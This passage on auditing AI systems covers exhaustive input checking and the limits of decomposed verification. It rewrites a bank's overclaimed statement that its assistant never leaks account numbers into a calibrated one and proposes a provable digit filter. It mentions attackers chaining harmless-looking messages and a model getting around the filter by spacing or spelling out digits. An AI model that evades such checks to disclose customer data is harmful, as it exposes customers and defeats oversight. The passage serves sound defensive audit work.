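If the inputs are short enough, an auditor can try them all. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a trillion four-word messages, which take about 12 days to check at a million runs per second. As long as other users' requests can't affect the output, routing makes no difference to this check, because it runs the complete model on every input the step can receive. But five-word messages would take 32 years. With a language model's usual vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even three-token messages would take about four years.

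Short inputs limit what the system can do. Suppose one sentence of a long contract renews it every year, and another, 80 pages later, exempts customers who signed before May. A step that reads only a few words can't read both sentences, so it has to rely on short summaries from other steps. The step that summarizes the second sentence has to include the exemption, even though nothing in its input shows that it will matter. The system could instead compare every pair of passages, as with the retrieved passages discussed earlier, but for 1,000 passages this takes 499,500 comparisons. Some judgements, such as whether a letter is sarcastic, may depend on an overall impression that no set of short messages conveys.

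The whole system can fail even if every step passes its check. The checks have to show that each step does what the other steps rely on, as in the example with the car's brakes and camera. An attacker might also find a series of harmless-looking messages that leads to a harmful result. Christiano aimed to make successful attacks harder to find, which is a weaker goal than proving that none exist.

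### Rewriting an audit claim

Suppose a bank announces: "We have verified that our assistant never reveals another customer's account number." The announcement is based on four checks of an invented mixture-of-experts model:

- Reviewers read 10,000 conversations, chosen at random from all those in June, and found no disclosure.
- Testers gave the assistant 2,000 excerpts from customer files, each up to 500 words long and each on its own, and it disclosed nothing.
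- Engineers found an expert whose label was "account numbers". Disabling it stopped the model from writing account numbers in 46 of 50 test prompts.
- Researchers drew attribution graphs for 20 refusals, which all showed a path from the word "account" to the refusal.

The reviewers may have overlooked something. Say they caught 90% of the disclosures that the bank planted in a separate test. If a share $p$ of June's conversations contained a disclosure, the chance of finding none in the sample would be $(1 - 0.9p)^{10{,}000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.033%, or one conversation in 3,000. If the assistant has 200,000 conversations a day, the result is compatible with as many as 67 disclosures a day. An accurate version of the announcement would be:

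> We reviewed 10,000 randomly chosen conversations from June and found none in which the assistant revealed another customer's account number. Assuming our reviewers catch 90% of such disclosures, we are 95% confident that fewer than one in 2,900 of June's conversations contained one. This estimate doesn't apply to later versions of the assistant or to a rise in deliberate attacks. The assistant also disclosed nothing when we gave it 2,000 short excerpts from customer files one at a time, but we haven't tested complete files. One expert often helps the model write account numbers, but in four of 50 tests the model wrote them without it. We can partly trace the information that led to 20 refusals, but we can't explain why the model attended to it. We have no proof that the assistant will never reveal an account number.

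The bank could make a stronger claim by adding a simpler component. Suppose account numbers have eight digits, and a short program checks every reply before the customer sees it. The program replaces any run of eight or more digits with asterisks, unless the run is exactly the customer's own account number. An engineer can prove that this program works for every possible reply, so the proof holds whichever experts the model selects and wherever it attends. The bank could then say that the assistant never shows a customer someone else's account number as eight digits in a row. It would have to specify "as eight digits in a row" because the model could still write the number with spaces or spell it out.
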